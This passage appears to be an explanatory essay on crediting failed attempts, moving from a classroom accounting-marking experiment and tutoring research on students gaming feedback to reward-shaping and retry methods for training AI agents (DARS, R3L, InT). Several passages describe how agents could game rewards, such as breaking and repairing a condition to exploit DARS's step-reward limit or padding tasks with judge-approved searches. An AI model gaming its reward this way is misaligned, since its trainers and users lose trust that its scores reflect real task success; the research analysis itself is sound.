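Suppose a firm buys a machine for $500, pays $200 in cash and borrows the rest. A student has to record three changes: equipment up by 500, cash down by 200 and debt up by 300. If the student gets the first two right but records the debt as falling by 300, the books no longer balance. A student in one section would get two points out of three for this answer, and a student in the other would get nothing, because that section gave credit only for a fully correct transaction.

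Pawliczek couldn't assign students at random, so he used strict marking for the section with the lower average on an aptitude test (42, compared with 52). After six weekly exams, 28 students in the strict section and 35 in the partial-credit section took a longer test. Three of its four parts could be marked both strictly and with partial credit, and the average scores on those parts are as follows.

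| Test marking | Strict section | Partial-credit section |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 50% |
| With partial credit | 81% | 75% |

The strict section did better with either kind of marking, but its lead was only about half as large with partial credit. That smaller lead is statistically significant only on the one-sided test that Pawliczek used, which assumes that strict marking couldn't have done harm. If the Michigan State gap depends similarly on the marking, ordinary marking would have shrunk it considerably too.

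Pawliczek also counted "impossible answers", which no set of facts could produce because they break the basic accounting equation. On a part of the test with 16 cases, the strict section averaged 5.5 of these and the partial-credit section averaged 7.7. Under partial credit, students could make this mistake and still earn points for single entries that didn't fit together.

Pawliczek's explanation is that a mark of two thirds looks like a pass, so students see no need to improve. Before the test, 75 percent of the strict section had come to his office for help, compared with 34 percent of the partial-credit section. After he switched nearly everyone to strict marking, the partial-credit section caught up in office visits and, by the last two exams, in scores too. He concedes that the lower marks may have mattered more than the rule that produced them, and that partial credit with a higher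 pass mark might have worked as well.

The experiment has other weaknesses. Pawliczek taught both sections himself and expected strict marking to work better, and three students left the strict section while none left the other. He also moved five strong students from strict marking back to partial credit for three exams. His theory predicted that their results would drop, and they didn't. But some of these students were getting nearly everything right, so the two rules gave them much the same marks.

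### Feedback while the work is still open

Research on tutoring has tested feedback given during the work instead of marks given after it. VanLehn's 2011 review of tutoring studies compared systems that respond to each step with systems that respond only to the answer. *Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning* (VanLehn, 2012) lists the results in standard deviations of students' scores.

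| Comparison | Average effect | Number of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-level tutoring against no tutoring | 0.31 | 165 |
| Step-level tutoring against no tutoring | 0.76 | 28 |
| Human tutoring against no tutoring | 0.79 | 10 |
| Step-level against answer-level tutoring | 0.40 | 2 |

The first two rows come from different sets of studies, with different students and subjects, so subtracting one from the other isn't a fair comparison. The last row is a direct comparison but rests on only two results. In a later experiment, VanLehn, Milner and colleagues reported in 2023 that a step-level tutor for turning word problems into algebra also beat an answer-level one, by 0.84 standard deviations.

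More detail doesn't keep adding to the benefit. Tutors that also discuss the reasoning behind a step did only 0.16 better than step-level tutors in 11 comparisons, and none of those differences was statistically reliable.

These results support telling students which steps are right, but they don't support giving marks for those steps. The step-level systems also give hints, and most are designed for the student to continue to a correct answer.

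### Guessing until it turns green

Students can use step feedback to avoid thinking. Researchers call this gaming the system, and it takes two main forms. In one, the student tries answers until the tutor accepts one. In the other, known as help abuse, the student clicks through the hints to reach the last one, which states the answer to the step.

According to *Why Students Engage in Gaming the System Behavior in Interactive Learning Environments* (2008), 10 to 40 percent of students game the system at least some of the time. *Do Performance Goals Lead Students to Game the System?* (2005) cites an earlier study in which frequent gamers learned 38 percent less than students who never gamed, after accounting for prior knowledge. Vanacore and colleagues (2024) add that gaming predicts poorer results on state tests and lower college enrolment. These findings don't prove that gaming causes the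 poor results, since students already struggling may game more. Vanacore and colleagues also note that gaming tends to accompany frustration.

In *What Do Students Do When Using a Step-Based Tutoring System?*, Ranganathan, VanLehn and Van de Sande (2014) studied ten students who talked aloud for two hours while solving physics problems on Andes. The researchers examined 283 episodes, each beginning when an entry turned red, meaning wrong, and ending when the student corrected or deleted it. One student drew a horizontal force at a slight tilt, ignored the hints and kept redrawing it until the fourth arrow turned green.

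When students tried to fix a mistake without help, they lost the chance to learn from it in 65 percent of episodes, by guessing, copying or giving up. With Andes's help, they lost it in 21 percent. The comparison probably makes the help look more effective than it was, because it includes quick reminders about slips such as a missing unit. Most of what the students learned was how to use Andes, and they learned new physics in only seven episodes.

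Students lost the opportunity more often by deleting the red entry than by guessing or abusing help. They deleted the entry in 64 episodes and raced through the hints in only 11.

Instant feedback can also undermine the Michigan State marking rule. In *Paper or Silicon*, Ardister, Recktenwald and Roccabianca (2024) moved some of the exam questions to a computer that showed students immediately whether an answer was right. A right answer earned 100 percent on the first try and 80 percent on a later one. On one loaded-beam problem, two of 16 students guessed that they should change a sign and got 80 percent for work that would have earned 0 on paper. Two others got full marks for flawed work that happened to give the right number. The computer could check whether an answer was right, but not whether a wrong one came from a slip or a misunderstanding of the problem.

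### What carries over to agents?

The shopping agent that bought the right jacket in the wrong size made a mistake similar to misreading a number. Correcting that one choice would have made the purchase right, so the attempt could earn 80 percent under the Michigan State rule. An agent that searches until it runs out of turns would earn nothing under that rule, because correcting a search doesn't supply the missing answer. First-error credit, however, could reward all of its searches.

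The rule would still have problems as a training reward. If every step shared a mark of 80 percent, the mark could reinforce the error along with the correct steps, as SGPO's single score could. A judge would also have to decide what would have happened without the error, which is easy for a subtraction but much harder when a different click would have led the agent to different pages.

Strict grading doesn't transfer well from students to AI agents. A student who gets 0 can read the solution, ask for help and try again the next week, and the strict courses gave students good reasons to do so. An agent trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get 0. Evidence that students learn more without partial credit is therefore a weak argument for training agents on outcomes alone, especially on tasks where they almost never succeed.

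Pawliczek's explanation doesn't transfer directly either, because GRPO uses a group average, not a pass mark that an agent could settle for. The memorizing habit could transfer more easily, because it requires only that familiar-looking work earns credit without leading to an answer. For example, an agent could learn to start every task with searches that its judge always approves.

Students' habit of guessing until a checker accepts their work could also carry over to AI agents, if an agent can resubmit easily and the reward doesn't depend on how it found the answer.

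Students' aims and beliefs also affect how they respond to a mark. Pawliczek imagines two students who both score 75 percent. One is delighted after a run of failures, while the other is disappointed because the score threatens a place on the honours list. *Fitting Software to Students*, an article from ISI, a research institute at the University of Southern California, reports that students who thought mathematical ability was fixed were more likely to guess. Teachers can try to change such beliefs. Digital Promise's *How to Recognize and Address Gaming the System* recommends messages explaining to students why gaming harms their learning.

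A designer can put a similar warning against endless searching in an agent's instructions, but the warning doesn't change what the reward favours.

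## What else can be done with a failed attempt?

Designers can reward a failed attempt for the task requirements it met at any point, or they can use its beginning as the starting point for a better attempt. In the second approach, the agent learns mainly from the better continuation, and the beginning gets little or no reward of its own. Neither approach requires assuming that everything before the first error deserves credit.

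### Crediting requirements instead of early steps

Chen and colleagues turned to the requirements of the task after first-error credit had ruined their shopping and search agents. Their method, Dependency-Aware Reward Shaping (DARS), published in October 2026, lists the conditions that a finished task must meet and records which ones depend on others. In a shopping task, choosing the right size is worth little if the product is wrong, but the price limit doesn't depend on the other conditions.

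After an attempt ends, a language model reads it and reports three kinds of event:

- **Verify:** the evidence shows that the agent has met a condition
- **Break:** a mistake makes a condition false
- **Repair:** the agent undoes the mistake, although the condition earns credit again only once the agent verifies it again

Fixed formulas turn these events into rewards. Each condition has a weight:

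w = exp(−λd)

Here d is the number of links between the condition and the nearest broken condition it depends on, and λ sets how quickly credit falls when something is broken. If everything a condition depends on is intact, its weight is 1. The progress score and the step reward are then

Φ = (sum of the weights of the verified conditions) / (number of conditions)

step reward = Φ after the step − Φ before it

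The paper's example has four conditions. Conditions 1 and 2 are both prerequisites for condition 3, which is a prerequisite for condition 4. Suppose the agent has met all four, so Φ is 1, and then breaks condition 1. That condition now counts for nothing, while condition 2 keeps its full weight. Condition 3 is one link below the break and condition 4 is two links below it, so

Φ = (1 + exp(−λ) + exp(−2λ)) / 4

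With λ = 1, the score drops to about 0.38 and the step earns −0.62. The table shows how λ changes the result.

| State | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four conditions met | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Condition 1 broken | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Condition 1 repaired but not yet verified | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Condition 1 verified again | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At λ = 0, the agent loses credit only for the condition that a mistake breaks. At λ = ∞, it loses credit for all the work that depends on the mistake, much as first-error credit removes credit for everything after the first error.

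The failed jacket purchase has five conditions: the product type, the price, waterproofing, the colour and the size. The last three depend on the product type.

| Step | Event | Φ afterwards | Step reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Searches | None | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Opens the right jacket | Verifies type, price and waterproofing | 0.6 | +0.6 |
| 3. Selects black | Verifies colour | 0.8 | +0.2 |
| 4. Selects large | Breaks size | 0.8 | 0 |
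| 5. Buys | None | 0.8 | 0 |

Choosing the wrong size adds no reward, but it also takes none away, because the agent had never met the size condition. The penalty has to come from GiGPO, the training method to which Chen and colleagues add DARS. If another attempt chose XX-large on the same page, it would earn 0.2, so choosing large would look worse by comparison. GiGPO also compares whole attempts, and that comparison still uses the real outcome.

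DARS also handles the shopping agent that kept clicking the same size without buying. The repeated clicks earn nothing because they meet no new condition. Under the instructions to the language model, an agent also loses credit for attributes and options if it leaves a product page, or ends the attempt there, without buying. This agent's score would fall from 1 to 0.4, the share for product type and price. In one recorded attempt, an agent opened a suitable bathroom light, left the page and came back. It earned +0.3, −0.3 and +0.3, so it gained nothing by leaving and returning.

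Those rewards are all 0.3 because most versions of DARS limit each step's reward to between −0.3 and +0.3. An agent could exploit this limit by breaking a condition and repairing it. If it breaks the first of three conditions in a chain, Φ falls by 0.83 but the agent loses only 0.3. It can then earn 0.3 for the repair and another 0.3 for verifying the condition again, a net gain of 0.3 for returning to where it started. Chen and colleagues looked for this behaviour in 57,600 training attempts in ALFWorld. Agents broke and repaired a condition in fewer than 2 percent of them, with no upward trend by the end of training, so they don't seem to have learned to exploit the limit.

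### How much does DARS gain?

The table gives success rates in percent, all from the team's own training runs.

| Task and model | GiGPO | With DARS |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5 billion parameters | 86.9 | 96.9 |
| ALFWorld, 7 billion | 98.1 | 98.6 |
| WebShop, 1.5 billion, after 150 updates | 65.6 | 70.6 |
| WebShop, 1.5 billion, after 200 updates | 74.3 | 74.5 |
| WebShop, 7 billion, extra training for a trained agent | 86.8 | 88.3 |
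| Search-R1, 7 billion, new questions | 39.5 | 41.6 |

Only the small model in ALFWorld gained a lot, and the larger one had little room to improve. In WebShop, the small model learned faster with DARS than with GiGPO, but GiGPO had caught up by update 200.

These comparisons mostly come from single training runs. Chen and colleagues tested each trained agent several times, which measures how much its score varies between tests but not between training runs. The GiGPO run in the first row ranged from 84.6 to 90.2 percent between updates 150 and 500, so a difference of two or three points elsewhere in the table may not reappear if the training is repeated.

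In another WebShop run with the 7-billion-parameter model, DARS raised the average shopping score from 85.7 to 87.9, while the share of perfect purchases fell from 77.3 to 76.2 percent. The drop is small enough to be noise, but the run shows that an agent can meet more requirements without fully satisfying more requests, which is a risk whenever a method rewards requirements separately.

### Do the dependencies matter?

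Chen and colleagues trained the small ALFWorld agent with four values of λ and took each run's best checkpoint.

| λ | Success |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90.2% |
| 0.5 | 94.3% |
| 1 | 91.4% |
| ∞ | 84.2% |

Cancelling all the work that depended on a mistake scored worst. That work may contain something worth learning, or a milder discount may limit the damage when the language model reports a mistake that didn't happen. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Given how much scores vary during training, the ten-point gap between λ = 0.5 and λ = ∞ is more convincing than the one-point gap between λ = 0 and λ = 1. In separate comparisons, λ = 1 beat λ = 0 by 6 points with the small model and by about 3 with the larger one.

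For WebShop, the researchers replaced the graph of requirements with a chronological chain, so a mistake reduced the credit for every later condition, even if that condition didn't depend on the mistake. Success was 49.0 percent with the chain and 63.2 percent with the graph. This is strong evidence that treating separate requirements as a sequence does harm, but not that the graph helps, because GiGPO without DARS scored 65.9 percent under comparable conditions. DARS scored higher, at 67.7 percent, only when the researchers removed the 0.3 limit on step rewards.

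DARS also depends on a correct list of conditions. With an early version of the instructions, the language model never listed the second object in household tasks that required two, and 12 percent of failed attempts received almost full marks for progress. More explicit instructions cut that to 2 percent.

The event reports are more consistent about achievements than about mistakes. When the same model read 1,000 failed attempts twice, its two sets of reports agreed well on which conditions the agent had met (a kappa of 0.84), less well on what it had broken (0.68) and least on what it had repaired (0.59). This favours a method that mainly rewards achievements. Consistent reports can still be wrong, and reviewers who checked 54 reports, mostly on difficult cases, found a serious error in 15 percent.

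The approach assumes that someone can list what a finished task requires, which Chen and colleagues name as a limitation. Such a list is easy to write for a purchase but much harder for an open-ended research question.

### Paying for facts and for answers

A list of requirements doesn't by itself make an agent finish. In Search-R1, the requirements are the facts the agent needs, in order, followed by an answer that the evidence supports. In the question about Gus Poyet's birth date, each of the two facts earns 0.3, so an agent that finds both but never answers still earns 0.6.

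Chen and colleagues therefore added an answer-commitment term. It adds 0.5 for a supported answer, subtracts 0.8 if the agent never answers, and applies a separate penalty of 0.3 for an answer that the evidence doesn't support. An agent that finds both facts now ends with 1.4 if it answers correctly and −0.2 if it never answers.

They tested the two kinds of reward separately and together, using the checkpoint that did best on a separate set of questions.

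| Reward added to GiGPO | Correct answers | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | |
| Answer commitment only | 24.6% | Answered without searching |
| Facts only | 36.9% | Later searched without ever answering |
| Both | 41.6% | Searched and answered |

Each reward on its own produced a worse agent than GiGPO did. Combining the rewards worked, but only with the right balance between them. When the researchers halved the reward for facts, accuracy was 39.7 percent, about the same as with GiGPO alone.

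### Retrying from the turn that went wrong

A failed attempt can also show an agent where to try something else. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *R3L*, train agents this way:

1. The agent makes four ordinary attempts at a task.
2. It reads each attempt, along with any feedback from the environment, and writes down what went wrong and which turn to restart from.
3. It continues from that turn with its own advice in the prompt.
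4. Training joins the original beginning to the new ending and removes the advice, so the agent has to learn the better behaviour without being told.

R3L's update excludes everything before the restart point, in both the original attempt and the retry. If the jacket shopper restarts from the choice of size and succeeds, training makes "XX-large" more likely and "large" less likely, but it does not train the earlier choices of search, product and colour. R3L also gives the best attempts in a group an advantage of 3 and triples the other positive advantages, because successes are rare on hard tasks and the penalties for failures could otherwise dominate the update.

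R3L can learn from a failure with no obvious wrong step, because it needs only a restart point from which the agent can do better. In one household task, an agent had to find a keychain and spent 25 steps revisiting the same places. All its moves were valid, but it never checked the armchair where the keychain was. In its reflection, the agent attributed the failure to the lack of a systematic search and chose to restart from the beginning. On the retry, it found the keychain at step 4 and finished in 8 steps.

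These are average rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1, in three text environments. ScienceWorld is a game about simple science experiments.

| Model and method | ALFWorld | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, GRPO | 0.720 | 0.614 | 0.366 |
| 1.5 billion, R3L | 0.928 | 0.663 | 0.385 |
| 7 billion, GRPO | 0.933 | 0.709 | 0.378 |
| 7 billion, R3L | 0.948 | 0.757 | 0.403 |

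R3L beat GRPO in every case here, but on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, GRPO scored higher in ALFWorld, 0.521 to R3L's 0.495.

Leaving the beginning out of the update contributed the least of R3L's three main parts. Removing that step lowered the small model's reward by only 0.014 in both ALFWorld and WebShop. When the retry succeeds and the original fails, GRPO's updates from the two attempts mostly cancel out on their shared beginning anyway. Removing the extra weight on successes lowered the reward by 0.047 in ALFWorld and 0.017 in WebShop. The effect of the retries is less clear. Without them, the small model scored 0.894 in ALFWorld in one comparison, while GRPO with only the extra weight on successes scored 0.807 in another.

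The agent also has to choose a useful restart point. Shi and colleagues compared its choices with reference labels, which for ALFWorld and WebShop came from people and another language model.

| 7-billion-parameter model, update 400 | Restart point within one step of the label | Retry success, right point | Retry success, wrong point |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 76% | 85% | 43% |
| WebShop | 60% | 51% | 14% |

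Finding the right restart point probably helps retries succeed, as the researchers conclude, but some tasks may be easier both to diagnose and to complete. In that case, these figures overstate how much better diagnosis alone would help. In WebShop, the average restart point settled at around the first turn, so the agent saved little of its earlier work.

Even with retries, R3L used fewer turns per task than GRPO when training the small model in ALFWorld (about 75 compared with 114), because it starts only half as many attempts from scratch. But R3L needs a reliable way to check success and an environment that can return to an earlier turn.

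### Writing one better step

Intervention Training (InT) adds a correction to the beginning of a failed attempt and trains the model to reproduce both. In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter model its own failed solution to a mathematics problem and a correct reference solution. The model compared the two, found the first error in the failed solution and wrote one step to replace it. Comparing two solutions is easier than solving the problem, so the model could often correct work that it couldn't have completed alone.

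The researchers tested these corrections on 334 problems that the model had failed to solve in 128 attempts. They gave it 32 tries from each of several starting points.

| Starting point | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|
| The problem alone | 40 |
| The steps before the first error | 31 |
| Those steps and the original error | 29 |
| Those steps and a correction written without the reference | 47 |
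| Those steps and a correction written with the reference | 80 |

The comparison in this table is fair because fresh attempts and correct beginnings got the same number of tries, unlike in the studies of VPPO and of restarts in programming. Continuing from correct beginnings solved nine fewer problems than starting afresh, a difference that could be chance. Some of those beginnings may also have contained errors that the model missed. Still, on these very hard problems, the model's own good beginnings seem to have helped little until it also had the next step. Beginnings helped much more in Fu and colleagues' experiment, but a stronger model had written them.

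The counts of solved problems are more reliable than the 22-fold increase in success rate that Yang and colleagues emphasize. Solving 29 problems takes at least 29 successes in 10,688 tries, a success rate of at least 0.27 percent, but the paper reports 0.07 percent for that row.

After collecting corrections for 1,076 hard problems, the researchers fine-tuned the model to imitate the beginning and the correction, then trained it with GRPO as usual. They chose what to imitate by testing several versions on 235 problems. The model solved 202 when it imitated the beginning and the correction. It solved 162 when it imitated only the correction, probably because a correction helps only if the model reaches the point where it applies. It solved 111 when it imitated the beginning, the correction, and the rest of the successful solution, and the researchers think adding the rest discouraged it from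 exploring other ways to finish.

InT reinforces the beginnings of failed attempts, since imitation makes them more likely. Unlike prefix credit, it always attaches a better next step, and it keeps only corrections from which the model reached the right answer at least once in 32 tries.

On 40 olympiad-level problems from IMO-AnswerBench, the original model scored 11.7 percent. GRPO alone raised the score to 23.5 percent, and InT followed by GRPO raised it to 25.6 percent. Imitating the reference solutions before GRPO gave 11.6 percent, so the model gained more from a short correction to its own work than from a complete solution in a different style. InT leads GRPO alone by 5.5 points in the paper's overall average, but that average includes the training problems. On the four test sets, the average lead is 3.0 points.

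InT depends heavily on the reference solution. Without it, the number of solved problems drops from 80 to 47. This dependence is acceptable for contest mathematics, where many datasets include solutions, but few agent tasks come with one.

### Repairing the reasoning with a teacher

Reference solutions can also teach a model to accept conclusions it can't justify. In *Learning from Repaired Reasoning*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave a 4-billion-parameter model the solutions to the AIME 2024 problems and asked it to solve them. Its accuracy rose from 71.7 to 99.2 percent. When the researchers excluded answers that borrowed a necessary result without deriving it, accuracy fell to 75.8 percent. On a 2025 contest problem, the model questioned where the number 56 came from, then accepted it "since the reference solution says this is the case".

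This matters for on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes a solution and learns to match a teacher's probabilities for each next word. In one version, the teacher is a copy of the student that can see the reference, so it may pass on conclusions the student cannot reach.

Root-cause-guided distillation gives the teacher more specific help. A separate language model finds the first substantive error in the student's failed solution and writes a corrected step that follows from the student's work. The student keeps the steps before the error, adds the corrected step and rewrites the rest. If the new answer is still wrong, the process repeats on the rewritten part. Of 100 failed solutions by a 1.7-billion-parameter model, 51 reached the right answer after one repair, 85 after two and 95 after three.

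When the repairs succeed, the student trains on the attempt as it stood before each repair. The teacher receives an explanation of the error and of what the step should have achieved for its guidance on the faulty step. For the correct beginning, it receives a short line of reasoning that leads to the corrected step, and its guidance there has a tenth of the weight. If the repairs fail, the teacher receives the full reference solution instead.

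| Model size | Before training | Teacher sees the reference | Root-cause-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 35.0 | 40.3 | 44.2 |
| 4 billion | 60.3 | 62.5 | 66.1 |
| 8 billion | 61.7 | 63.3 | 66.9 |

These are average percentages on three contests of 30 problems each. The gain over ordinary distillation is similar at all three sizes, which makes it more believable than if it rested on any single row.

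On the smallest model, guidance for the beginning helped only at a low weight. The average was 42.5 percent without guidance, 44.2 at a weight of 0.1, 42.5 at 0.2 and 40.6 at 0.3. Shen and colleagues warn that other settings also differed between these runs. The 1.7-point gain is also only about 6 of 360 answers. Skipping the check that the student could finish from the repair had a larger effect, lowering the average to 40.6 percent.

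This method needs the most outside help, since it uses a reference solution, a second model to diagnose errors, and a teacher. As with InT, the evidence for it comes only from mathematics.

### What must each method know about the error?

All of these methods use some judgement about what went wrong, but they differ in what happens when the judge blames a step after the real error, such as step 6 when the error was at step 4.

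| Method | What it must know | Treatment of the beginning | Effect of the late call |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-error credit | The first error | Rewards it | Rewards the error |
| DARS | The task's requirements and which ones the agent met | Rewards the requirements it met | May overpay for work that depends on the error |
| R3L | A turn from which the agent can do better | Leaves it alone | Leaves the error alone and may teach the agent to recover from it |
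| InT | The first error and a better step | Imitates it | Imitates the error |
| Root-cause-guided distillation | The first error, its cause and a repair | Guides it weakly | Corrects the error only weakly |

R3L is the safest method when the error is marked too late, because it neither rewards nor penalizes the beginning. Marking the error too early does more harm in R3L, as in VPPO, because it penalizes the sound steps that follow. Marking it too late could harm InT the most, although InT's check that a correct answer is reachable should remove many of the bad cases.

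R3L and DARS can both help with an agent that searches without answering. R3L can restart the agent at a turn where it had enough evidence, and if the retry answers correctly, the agent becomes more likely to answer and less likely to search again. With DARS, the designer has to foresee the problem and add a reward for answering.

R3L can still leave bad habits in place. If an agent opens every task with three pointless searches and always restarts after them, training never discourages those searches. R3L's extra weight on the best attempts could also teach the agent to settle for near misses. If the reward gives partial credit and every attempt fails, the best failure gets the full advantage of 3, so buying the right jacket in the wrong size could become more likely. As written, the rule would also reward every attempt in a group of equally bad failures, so anyone using it should exclude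 such groups.

InT has a different weakness. Its training text stops at the correction, so the model never practises finishing at that stage. In mathematics, later GRPO training rewards only right answers, which should restore the habit of finishing. An agent that almost never succeeds would learn little from GRPO, so it would be safer to include the commitment step in the text it imitates.
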